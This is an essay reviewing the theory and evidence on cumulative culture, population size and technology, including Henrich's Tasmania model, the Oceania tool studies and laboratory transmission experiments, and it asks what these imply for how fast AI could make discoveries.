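An AI could also read everything humans have written and apply its greater intelligence to it. Levy thinks this would give the AI a decisive advantage only if the world didn't change, because otherwise knowledge goes out of date and someone has to keep adding to it. This reply is weak unless people have to make the additions, and Levy later argues that they don't.

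Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AIs developing cumulative culture. They could also improve the process, for instance by adjusting the biases that determine which innovations they adopt, or by simulating many versions of a practice and keeping the best. The result would be a "cultural ratchet", in which each generation of machines gets better at building up knowledge. This could happen alongside an explosion in individual intelligence or instead of one. Levy admits that we know even less about how to improve cumulative culture than about how to improve intelligence.

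He is nevertheless optimistic about what would happen to humans, because he thinks AIs would want our disagreement. Groups whose members all think alike tend to drift towards more extreme versions of what they already believed. A wider range of views protects against this, so AIs would have a reason to keep humans alive, comfortable and doing research. Humans would also pick up the AIs' inventions, much as rival societies have always borrowed from each other.

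Diversity is valuable, but AIs wouldn't necessarily need humans to provide it. They could train systems on different data or for different purposes. If a machine needed an hour to answer an argument and a human colleague needed a month, waiting for the human to disagree would slow the machine down. Levy concedes that AIs might simulate diversity or outpace us culturally, and that superintelligence might not need culture at all. He thinks we would need detailed models of these processes to say how likely each outcome is.

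Levy was writing about danger, and his argument gives little reason to think discovery would be slow. It is a reason to expect less from one brilliant machine working alone, but a population of machines could still accumulate knowledge as humanity did, with better tools.

### Henrich's worries and Patel's answers

Henrich developed much of the theory behind the culture view. In the 2025 interview, Patel suggested to him that AIs could copy everything they know, send each other their brain states instead of words, and grow in number almost without limit. Henrich agreed that this could greatly expand the collective brain, but he worried that AIs might lose features of human life that look like defects.

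Human knowledge accumulates partly through chance meetings. Henrich described a study that used mobile phone data to track which coffee shops people in Silicon Valley went to. Companies were more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees went to the same shops. Patel answered that an AI wouldn't need chance meetings, because it could in effect meet everyone at once. He suggested that an AI that could hold the whole internet in its working memory would see us as we see the people of Tasmania, who were cut off from everyone else by the sea.

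Henrich also said that a huge number of innovations began when someone copied something incorrectly and got a better result. Patel replied that people had been complaining about AI models making things up, but that this is not so different from creativity. Henrich allowed that there might be a way to harness it. Random errors are easy to add to a computer system, but it is harder to notice which of a million errors is an improvement.

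Wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises also keep forcing human societies to deal with something new, and Henrich worried about an AI population that was too uniform and too sheltered. For example, he doubted that an AI would have thought of the medieval Church's rules on marriage, which he argues broke up Europe's large kin groups and eventually helped bring about the modern world.

Patel replied that AIs could explore more cultures than humans can. Nobody knows how to reproduce what made the early SpaceX effective, whether in another company or in SpaceX itself 20 years later. If SpaceX had consisted of AIs, its owners could have made a thousand copies and set each to work on a different hardware problem, while also trying out rival teams with other ways of working. Henrich objected that a practice that works now may fail in a decade, when conditions have changed. But he liked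 the idea, and added that keeping many different variants would solve this problem. Patel did not really answer the point about shocks, although AIs that worked in the real economy would presumably meet plenty of them.

Of these worries, uniformity seems the most serious. Suppose ten reviewers each miss a certain kind of error one time in five. All ten will miss it about once in ten million times if their mistakes are independent, but one time in five if they are exact copies that fail in the same places. Exact copying is the main advantage Patel claims for AI, but here it removes the benefit of having many reviewers, since even a million copies would catch no more of these errors than one. Developers could deliberately make their systems different from one another, but the systems would then share knowledge less easily than identical ones.

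Patel also raised evidence that is harder to square with Henrich's theory. The internet connected billions of people at almost no cost, which should have caused a surge of innovation if the theory is right. Henrich agreed that it should have done more than it has, and had no full explanation. Part of the answer may be that people need to meet before they trust each other with ideas. Even in this century, a direct flight between two cities increases the flow of ideas between them. Copies of one AI might not need to build up trust. If so, the internet's disappointing effect is weak evidence about them, though it does show that cheap connection alone is not enough to produce a surge of innovation.

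Patel then argued that individual intelligence must set some limit on what a group can achieve. Ants have farming, livestock and a division of labour, he said, but no amount of selection will get them to the moon. Henrich replied that most human societies never got to the moon either, and that those that did had first evolved better standards of evidence. He agreed, though, that chimpanzees could not have developed the scientific method without changes to their genes. That point helps the case for rapid progress, since superintelligent AIs could gain from both better minds and better culture. Both also agreed that a single superintelligence, or "John von Neumann times 10", as Patel put it, would matter less than people tend to think.

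### A society of machines, or a very good library?

Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and they see signs of social thinking inside individual models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The group reports that in two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, this chain contains something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct each other. The debates became more common during training even though developers rewarded only correct answers. When the researchers deliberately encouraged the conversational style, accuracy improved.

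They also describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and then combine the results. No human group can do this kind of social learning, because people can't copy themselves.

Their example of an emerging society is less impressive. They mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an "embryonic" glimpse of the future. An early analysis by David Holtz of Columbia University, quoted by Ramos in *Emergent Behavior*, found that 93.5 per cent of the comments there received no reply. Agents that don't answer each other are not accumulating much knowledge. But the site was only days old, and more careful tests have had mixed results. In *TerraLingua* (2026), for instance, AI agents built on one another's work under some conditions, while under others their societies collapsed.

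These points are compatible with rapid progress. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single godlike mind, but they think the intelligence explosion has in a sense already begun. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Ramos also quotes, agrees. He says humans became far more capable over the past few centuries because they got smarter as a network, and that machines are now doing the same thing much faster.

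James Evans also co-wrote a more sceptical article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In it, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to think of large models, such as those behind chatbots, as intelligent agents. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi (2025), another co-author, explains that a cultural technology is one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from the thousands of people who wrote applications before.

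A market price summarizes an enormous amount of information about who wants what, but leaves out most of the detail. Farrell and colleagues think large models do something similar for text and pictures. Because developers design them to be right on average, they tend to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. That would be a weakness in a scientist, whose job is to deal with new situations.

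This is an argument against expecting superintelligence from larger versions of the same models. Farrell and colleagues still think AI could accelerate science, and they point out that modern science depended on the new cultural technologies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including journals, coffee houses and fast mail. They also accept that someone may one day build artificial agents that find things out for themselves.

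In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi say the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is its latest stage. Their comparisons with print and bureaucracy suggest a slower timetable, because both took generations to change society. But print was slow partly because people had to learn to read, write the books and act on them. If AI systems do some of the reading, writing and acting, the history of print is a poor guide to how long the changes will take.

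### The products of culture without the process

A critic could accept all of this and still object that AI has only the *products* of human culture. A model learns from the papers, manuals and arguments people left behind, but it did not take part in the trying, failing, quarrelling and teaching that produced them. On the culture view, that process is what generates new knowledge.

Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, defend a version of this after AI systems had begun to solve major open problems in mathematics. They borrow the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intellect, which is frozen knowledge, and the restless human intelligence that produced it. They see a language model as frozen knowledge that can talk and act. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, likewise argues that general intelligence depends on institutions,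 incentives and transmission between generations, and that making models larger won't supply these.

Yet Farrell and Shalizi also say that a brilliant mathematician can reach new ideas by combining other people's insights, which may come from distant parts of the literature. A machine that has read all of it should be good at that. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reports that researchers can use a field's published work to predict which discoveries independent scientists will make at nearly the same time. If existing papers point so clearly to the next result, a machine that has read them all already has much of what it needs to find it.

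*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes language models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents in it, since they now help create, pass on and filter ideas. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that people and AIs have already started a cumulative culture that includes machines, by filling the internet with material that later models learn from.

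The objection is stronger for know-how that nobody wrote down. When people brought bitter manioc from South America to Africa, they didn't bring the long method of preparing it. According to Henrich, Africans began eating it badly processed straight away, and it made them ill. Even people who have a skill often can't explain it. When anthropologists asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows, the hunters understood some of the mechanics but not the importance of how the wood compresses. An AI would not learn about that importance from Hadza bow-makers, even if it read every interview with them.

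Levy notes that some know-how may depend on having a body, so an AI would need a suitable body to acquire it. But he doesn't think this puts it out of reach. An AI that controlled a robot or a laboratory could learn by practice, as an apprentice does. Once one system had the skill, others could get it by copying, without anyone having to explain it, whereas a human master has to train each apprentice separately. Unwritten know-how may therefore delay AI at first and later become one of its greatest advantages, at least in fields where practice is quick.

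Whether AI systems would accumulate knowledge better than people depends on whether they can keep what they learn on the job. In early 2026 they were bad at this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, says that learning on the fly did not work, and questions how useful it would be if a new model replaced the old one every two months. Farrell and Shalizi say that the largest models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals. An AI can still save notes and code for its successors, as people do. But a system that relies on notes does not yet have the advantage over human culture that Patel describes, in which every copy has all the skill and judgement of the original.

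Judgement about which ideas deserve more work is the hardest kind of know-how to copy, because nobody is sure what it consists of. In *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview with the mathematician, Patel gives an example from astronomy. Copernicus's sun-centred model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient earth-centred model. A research programme that kept only the theories that were most accurate at the time would have discarded it. It survived because some astronomers thought it was promising, for reasons that Patel says we can't articulate well enough to train into an AI.

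A large enough population of AIs could keep pursuing theories that look wrong. If there were a million AI researchers, a thousand of them could work on such theories. They would still need a way to find out which of those theories was right, and more thinking would not always be enough. Kepler, for example, corrected Copernicus's circular orbits using measurements that Tycho Brahe had spent decades collecting.

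## Population size and technology: the model and the archaeological record

On the culture view, if a company could run a million AI researchers, the size of that population should help a good deal, because a larger connected population has more chances to find improvements and to keep them. Much of the argument about how large the effect is goes back to a short formula that Henrich (2004) derived in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few tools.

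### How the model works

Imagine *N* people learning to make fishing nets, each with a numerical skill level, *z*. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous one. Most end up worse than that person, because watching someone work reveals only part of what they know. A few end up better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those.

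Two numbers describe the copying. The first, α (alpha), is how far the most common result falls below the master's skill, and it is large when the skill is hard to pick up. The second, β (beta), is how widely the results scatter, and it is large when learners interpret the skill in very different ways. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the high side, which statisticians use for extremes such as the worst flood of a century.

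The average skill then changes in two steps:

1. Learners aim at the best person, not at the average one. With a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aiming at that person therefore gains β ln *N*.
2. Learners miss. On average they land α − 0.577β below the master. The long upper tail makes this a little less than α, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes with the distribution.

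Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in mean skill per generation, Δz̄:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves if this is above zero, which requires *N* to be larger than a critical population:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Below that size, each generation is on average worse than the last, even though everyone copies the best person available.

If α is seven times β, the critical population is about 616. Each learner has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the master, so a village with 100 learners would produce such a person only once in eleven or twelve generations, and the skill would decline in between. A population of 10,000 would produce about nine in every generation.

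The critical size depends on the skill. If α/β is 5, about 83 learners are enough, but if it is 8, the population needs about 1,700. So a population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would keep improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one.

Copying errors are necessary for progress in this model. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero, the whole population would match its best member after one generation, and nothing would change after that. Henrich likewise told Patel that many innovations began as copying mistakes. A population of AIs that copied each other exactly would therefore need some other source of variation.

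### An illustration for AI populations

Henrich built the model for people learning crafts, and I know of no measurements of α and β for AI researchers, so what follows is an illustration, not a forecast.

 Keep α/β at 7 and start with 10,000 learners.

| Change | Gain in skill per generation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79β | 1 |
| 10 million learners | 9.70β | 3.5 times |
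| No typical shortfall (α = 0) | 9.79β | 3.5 times |
| Generations a thousand times shorter | 2.79β | 1,000 times |

Multiplying the number of learners by a thousand multiplies the pace by only about 3.5, because in the formula the pace depends on the logarithm of the population. Every tenfold increase in population adds 2.3β to the pace, whether it brings in 90,000 learners or 90 million. Raising the pace a thousandfold through population growth alone would require a population so large that writing it out would take more than 1,200 digits.

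Shortening the cycle time has a much larger effect because the process repeats more often. If a human generation takes 25 years, a cycle a thousand times shorter takes about nine days. In this model, someone who accepts the culture view and still expects AI to be fast should base that expectation mainly on shorter cycles, and much less on the number of copies.

A better reasoner can infer more from watching the master, which reduces α, the typical shortfall. α could even be negative, meaning that the typical learner improves on the master. Henrich allows for this with simple skills but thinks it is rare otherwise, because people will already have made the improvements that ordinary experience suggests. But which improvements experience suggests depends on the learner. If a superintelligence could usually improve on whatever it studied, as the intelligence view holds, α would be negative,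 there would be no critical population, and a single machine could make steady progress.

Several of the model's assumptions could fail for AI, or for science in general. For example, the model assumes that skill has no ceiling and never gets harder to improve. But there is a limit to how straight an arrow can be, and a more advanced skill is probably harder to copy, so α should rise as *z* does.

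Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulated whole societies to see when technology keeps growing. They represented a society's technology and its needs as two strings of ones and zeros. A closer match gave the society more resources for changing either string, while maintaining a long string of badly matched technology used up a lot of resources. The vast majority of societies ran out of resources and stopped developing. Growth without limit was extremely rare. The simulation has debatable assumptions of its own, but it shows that variation and selection do not automatically produce endless growth.

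Henrich also assumes that learners can see at once who is best, without collecting data. This is reasonable for fishing nets, because anyone can count the catch. But if it takes a two-year trial to find out which of several drugs works, faster thinking will not shorten the cycle to nine days.

The number of learners may be misleading too, since identical copies tend to share the same mistakes. But the logarithm may understate the value of having more learners. It describes how good the best learner becomes at a single skill, whereas in the economist Michael Kremer's growth model, the rate of technological progress rises in proportion to population.

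### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge connected it to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the bridge and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived about 10,000 years later, the Tasmanians had around 24 kinds of tool, the simplest technology of any people known at the time. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, barbed fishing spears, nets and sewn bark canoes.

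The Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, but they once made bone tools, which archaeologists have found at sites up to 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools were gone. Fish bones disappeared from the island's sites at around the same time, and Tasmanians later told Europeans who offered them fish that the idea of eating it disgusted them. Their stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer.

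Henrich argues that isolation reduced the number of people Tasmanians could learn from. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, excludes children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 800 learners for each set of crafts. That could have been enough for stone tools but too few for harder skills. The model assumes everyone has the same mental abilities, so the explanation does not depend on Tasmanians being less able than their neighbours.

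To test whether the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools, Henrich compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. The Fuegians also lived on seals, birds and shellfish in a cold, windy climate, but they had bows, nets, several kinds of barbed spear and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

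Small populations can also lose a skill by accident, if the few people who have it die without teaching anyone. Henrich doubts that such accidents fully explain the losses, because people could have reinvented bone tools or warm clothing in the next three thousand years. In his model they might have done so repeatedly, but each time the skill would have faded because there were too few good learners to maintain it.

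### Fishing gear in the Pacific

Evidence from a single island cannot establish a general relationship between population and technology. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering equipment of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Islands suit this comparison because researchers can estimate each island's population and how much contact its people had with others. The ten societies also shared a cultural ancestry and gathered food from similar seas.

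Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and tools with more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, so the returns to population diminished steeply, as they do in Henrich's model. The pattern was loose, though. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia, with 1,500 people.

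*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found a similar relationship among 40 small-scale farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of running out of food, the main rival explanation, added no significant explanatory power.

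### The dispute over the evidence

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and most of the evidence for it. Their case is most persuasive on Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long afterwards, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building bark canoes, mining ochre and performing elaborate songs and dances. If a small population loses its hardest skills first, it should have lost some of these before it lost bone points.

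In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered most of the criticisms but left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. They added that we should consider everything a tool was used for. Some of the bone points may have been for sewing warm clothes, in which case the Tasmanians also lost a way of making them. Even so, Tasmania now looks like a possible example of the theory rather than strong evidence for it.

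Vaesen and colleagues also object that people don't usually copy the best person in the population. In small societies they seem to learn mostly from their parents, and simulations in which everyone does so show no link between population and skill. Henrich had already covered a mixture of the two in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes:

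Δz̄ = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

With *p* at one tenth, skill changes at a tenth of the speed, but the critical population is the same. The link between population size and skill disappears only if nobody ever learns from an outstanding stranger. The reply seems right on this point, since people evidently do learn this way. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, boys learn most skills from their fathers but also learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

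Another disagreement is about what makes a technology complex. Henrich measures complexity by how hard a technology is to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) used a definition based on Herbert Simon's work, in which complexity depends on how a technology's parts affect one another. Population size mattered much less in the resulting model. Henrich and his co-authors point out that the population effect returned in this model when learners copied the best person. The weaker effect is still relevant to science, where changing one part of a theory or machine often upsets the rest.

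Vaesen and colleagues then found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Two supported the population hypothesis. Four of the other six linked complex tools only to environmental risk, such as an unreliable food supply. Even the two favourable studies did not account for specialisation. Larger societies tend to have full-time smiths and carpenters, who may make more complex things because they practise more.

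Henrich and colleagues reply that the unfavourable studies used the wrong population size. The *N* in the model is the number of people who share knowledge, which can be far larger than the number in a band or village. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although they intermarried and met for yearly rituals. They compare this to counting the kinds of tool in American cities and expecting the bigger cities to have more. Some of the population figures were also doubtful. The usual source puts the North Foothills Yokuts of California at 360 people, while another puts them at 3,900.

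This is a fair criticism of those studies, but it makes the theory harder to test, because contact with neighbours could explain away any negative result unless researchers measure that contact separately. The island study came closest to doing so, but *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that its data do not support Henrich's model. Laboratory tests of group size can control contact directly, but they last hours instead of generations.

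According to Henrich and his co-authors, the anthropologist Adrian Bell tried to measure α and β in the field by studying women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, as the model assumes, and Bell's estimates implied that the technique could be lost if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had already lost it once, after European contact, and began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

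The evidence suggests that larger connected populations often have more technology, especially on islands and among farmers, and that each extra person has a modest effect. We can infer little from it about the exact relationship between population size and technology. None of these studies comes close to testing what would happen with ten million learners who could all consult one another in seconds.

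### When brains and culture feed each other

Henrich's model holds mental ability fixed, whereas Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) let it evolve in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that natural selection enlarged brains because brains store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal learns it by itself or from others.

In their computer simulation, animals live in groups, learn, sometimes migrate to another group, and survive or die. A larger brain can hold more knowledge but needs more energy. Knowledge helps an animal survive, and how much it helps depends on the animal's surroundings. The animals also inherit tendencies, such as how much they rely on social learning, and these evolve along with their brains.

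In many runs of the model, brains grow until the benefit of extra knowledge no longer outweighs the extra food a larger brain needs. In some runs, brain growth and knowledge growth keep reinforcing each other, as in Henrich's account of human evolution, until the group has cumulative culture.

This runaway growth needs several conditions at once. Animals have to copy accurately, or knowledge is lost. They also have to be fairly good at learning on their own, or there is little worth copying. Knowledge has to bring large benefits in their environment, and breeding must not be limited almost entirely to a few individuals. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this a "narrow evolutionary pathway", which might help explain why only one species has gone so far along it.

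The simulation shows that such a process could work, not that it happened. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) supports the idea with findings that primates with larger brains tend to learn more from each other, live longer and form larger groups, and with similar findings for whales and dolphins. But it notes that the idea is compatible with other theories of why brains grew, so these correlations don't favor it over the others.

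One forum post uses the simulation to argue that sudden progress in AI is more plausible than it might seem. According to the post, our ancestors first became moderately good at individual learning, and then social learning took off. It argues that AI is stuck at the first stage and that its intelligence will rise very quickly once it passes a threshold. The post also responds to the claim, made by Christiano and others, that evolution was not selecting for the abilities behind technology until late. In the simulation, selection rewards learning all along, and a take-off still occurs.

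The conclusion about AI doesn't follow from the simulation. The simulated take-off is fast by evolutionary standards, but the human one took a couple of million years, and the model gives no way to convert that timescale into months or years of AI research. The reply to Christiano is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers built the reward for knowledge into the model. The simulation therefore can't show whether the forests where chimpanzees evolved offered such a reward.

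AI has not followed the proposed sequence either. Developers first trained language models on an enormous amount of human culture, then trained them to reason and solve problems for themselves. Copying was useful to the models from the start because people had already discovered things worth copying.

The possibility of a feedback loop does carry over to AI. In the simulation, knowledge makes larger brains sustainable by keeping animals alive. In an AI company, useful models bring in money, which pays for more computing power and so for better models. Whether such a loop accelerates or dies out depends on Yudkowsky's *k*, and we cannot infer *k* for AI from the simulation.

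## Experiments on accumulation in people, apes and machines

In a laboratory, researchers can control who learns from whom and watch what gets passed on, although a "generation" may last only half an hour and the technology is a toy. Psychologists and anthropologists have run such experiments on children, apes, monkeys and students, and some researchers now run them on AI systems.

### One puzzle box, three species

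Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave the same kind of puzzle box to nursery-school children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. It had three stages, each building on the one before. Pushing a door sideways released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released some apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still and released a grape. (The children got stickers, which became larger and more attractive at each stage.)

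| | Number tested | Hours with the box | Stopped at stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 4 | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | about 20 | 53 | 2 | 0 |

The children treated the box as a shared activity. They told each other what to do ("push that button there") 23 times and gave away stickers they had won 215 times. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what others did. Seven of the eight who never solved the first stage had no such help. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together. They also tested other explanations, such as dominant animals monopolizing the box or theft discouraging the animals that found solutions, and found little support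 for them.

The experiment shows accumulation in the strict sense only if a child working alone couldn't have reached the last stage, and Dean and colleagues never tested this. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports such a test, in which children reached the last stage without social support. So the box may partly have measured how good each species is at puzzles. Dean and colleagues argue that a child's ability can't explain why the well-taught children did better, since the teaching came from somebody else. But time at the box could explain it, because a child who spent longer there could have had more practice, received more advice and collected more stickers.

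Chimpanzees are also better at learning from others than these numbers suggest. In 2024, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues reported in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* that chimpanzees learned from others a skill they had failed to invent themselves. Such learning is one part of accumulation, which also requires repeated improvement.

The most useful result for the argument about superintelligence comes from four further groups of chimpanzees. In each, the researchers trained one female to work the box all the way to the grape and then let the others watch her. Watching her made little difference. These chimpanzees had an expert available, as Amundsen had the Netsilik, but most of them couldn't learn from her. Learning from others takes mental ability too, and this experiment can't separate that ability from general intelligence, so supporters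 of both the intelligence view and the culture view can cite the result.

### What larger groups are good for

The next experiment varied only the size of the group. According to *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, Maxime Derex and his colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video about how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one on a computer, which scored the design by how much food it would catch. They did this 15 times, and after each round they saw their teammates' designs and scores.

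Most players began with worse designs than the one in the video. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten it. The two larger group sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups seems to level off quickly, at least for this task.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The dispute was about the net, the harder design. They calculated that more of the large groups had given up on it than would be expected if their members were as capable as the members of small groups. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that individuals in larger groups were, if anything, more likely to be drawing nets at the end, although this trend was not statistically significant.

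In the reply, Derex estimates that a player working alone would have an 80 per cent chance of drawing the simple arrowhead in the last round and a 20 per cent chance of drawing the net. If players choose independently, the chance that a group of *n* still has at least one net-maker is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 36 per cent for a pair, 59 per cent for four people, 83 per cent for eight and 97 per cent for sixteen. A larger group is therefore more likely to keep the hard skill, even if its members are no better at it. Derex regards this as the main way group size is supposed to matter.

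This kind of benefit matters little for AI, because a company can preserve a skill by saving a file. A larger AI population might still produce more improvement, but the experiments on this are harder to interpret. Derex and Mesoudi report in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* that larger groups did better in five experiments by four research groups, but not in a couple of others. Most of these experiments let people combine what they saw from several teammates, whereas Henrich's model has each learner copy one person, so the results neither confirm nor refute his formula.

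In the student experiment, the researchers varied how social the students were but did not try to vary how smart they were. The experiment therefore can't show that "it's better to be social than smart", although Henrich told Science News that it did.

### Too many links

More connection seems to help only up to a point, as with the electric car. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with groups of six people, who each had 72 tries at mixing a virtual remedy for a virus.

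Players chose three ingredients at a time from an initial set of six. Two of the 56 possible mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those with B1 to B2 and then B3. A group needed both A3 and B3 to get any further. In some groups, every player saw what all five others had made. In the rest, players worked in three pairs, and from the 36th try onwards individuals occasionally visited another pair.

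| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone found a good new ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two tries, so the whole group followed the same path. On average, these groups stopped improving after 35 tries. The pairs were slower but often followed different paths, and every group that found both A3 and B3 combined them.

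In Derex and Boyd's task, players had to combine two separate lines of work to make progress. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, players searched a map and could jump to any point on it, and better-connected groups did better. Copying was also effortless in Derex and Boyd's task. If a skill took years to learn, a pair working alone might lose it before any visitor arrived. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may suit skills that are hard to learn, while sparse ones may suit ideas that are easy to copy and judge.

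*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* explores the same trade-off in a computer model. In fully connected populations, accumulation grew with the logarithm of population size, much as in Henrich's formula. When the modellers varied the number of links instead, whether more links helped depended on the measure of progress. Adding links always raised the highest level of development, but the average payoff peaked at an intermediate number of links, and the number of different innovations fell.

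AI systems copy each other easily, so too many connections between them may do harm. A company could prevent this with little effort by keeping some of its AI teams apart for a while, whereas human scientists can't easily avoid learning each other's results.

### The wheel that improved without anyone understanding it

The intelligence view holds only if reasoning can replace a good deal of trial and error. An experiment that Maxime Derex and three colleagues published in 2019 seems to count against this. They gave students in Lille a wheel with a weight on each of its four spokes. The students set each weight at one of 12 distances from the hub, which allows 20,736 combinations, and the wheel then rolled down a sloping track a metre long. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and how far they put the wheel off balance in a direction that gave it a good start.

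The students worked in chains of five, with five tries each. Everyone after the first person could see the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed of the final try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. After their tries, the students were shown ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 right and the last averaged 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved even though the wheels had become much faster.

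In another 14 chains, people also wrote down a theory for the next person, which made no clear difference to the speed. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited one, only six got a theory that covered both factors that mattered. Those who inherited a theory about only one factor mostly explored settings that fitted it, and understood the other factor less well than people who had inherited no theory.

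In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak's team in Lyon soon questioned the understanding test. Each question had three possible answers: the first wheel, the second wheel or "no difference", which was always wrong. Someone who expected the three answers to be correct equally often might choose "no difference" a third of the time and get a low score despite understanding the wheel fairly well. The team built its own wheel and wrote new tests without that option. This time, understanding improved along with speed.

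In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues report a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels got faster again. The written theories improved clearly over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Scores on the pairs test rose only slightly and were unrelated to the quality of people's theories or the speed of their wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels, when they had practised building them.

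This is good evidence that people learned something about the wheel, but weaker evidence that what they learned made it faster. Every chain in Gothenburg passed on theories, so there was no comparison group without them. Inheriting fast wheels also gives a person better material for a theory, which could produce the same correlation. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a later paper on experiments of this kind, still concludes from the evidence that accumulation can occur without accurate understanding, as long as people selectively copy what worked.

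### Can understanding replace trial and error?

Even if the Lille result is entirely right, it shows that people can improve a device without understanding it, but not that understanding wouldn't have helped. Almost nobody in the experiment fully understood the device, so we can't tell what a chain of people who did would have achieved.

Even in Lille, the students' settings clustered in places that made physical sense, and Derex's team thought their intuitions about physics had sped up the improvement. Each chain made only 25 tries, with more than 20,000 settings possible. Selection worked well partly because people had already ruled out most of the bad options without trying them.

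The wheel is also a problem that reasoning could solve almost completely. A competent programmer could simulate it and check all 20,736 settings, using the real wheel only for a few runs to measure things like friction. Students with a background in physics or engineering did no better on the Lille test than the others, so knowing some physics was not enough. The advantage comes from turning the theory into a calculation and carrying it out, which machines do very well.

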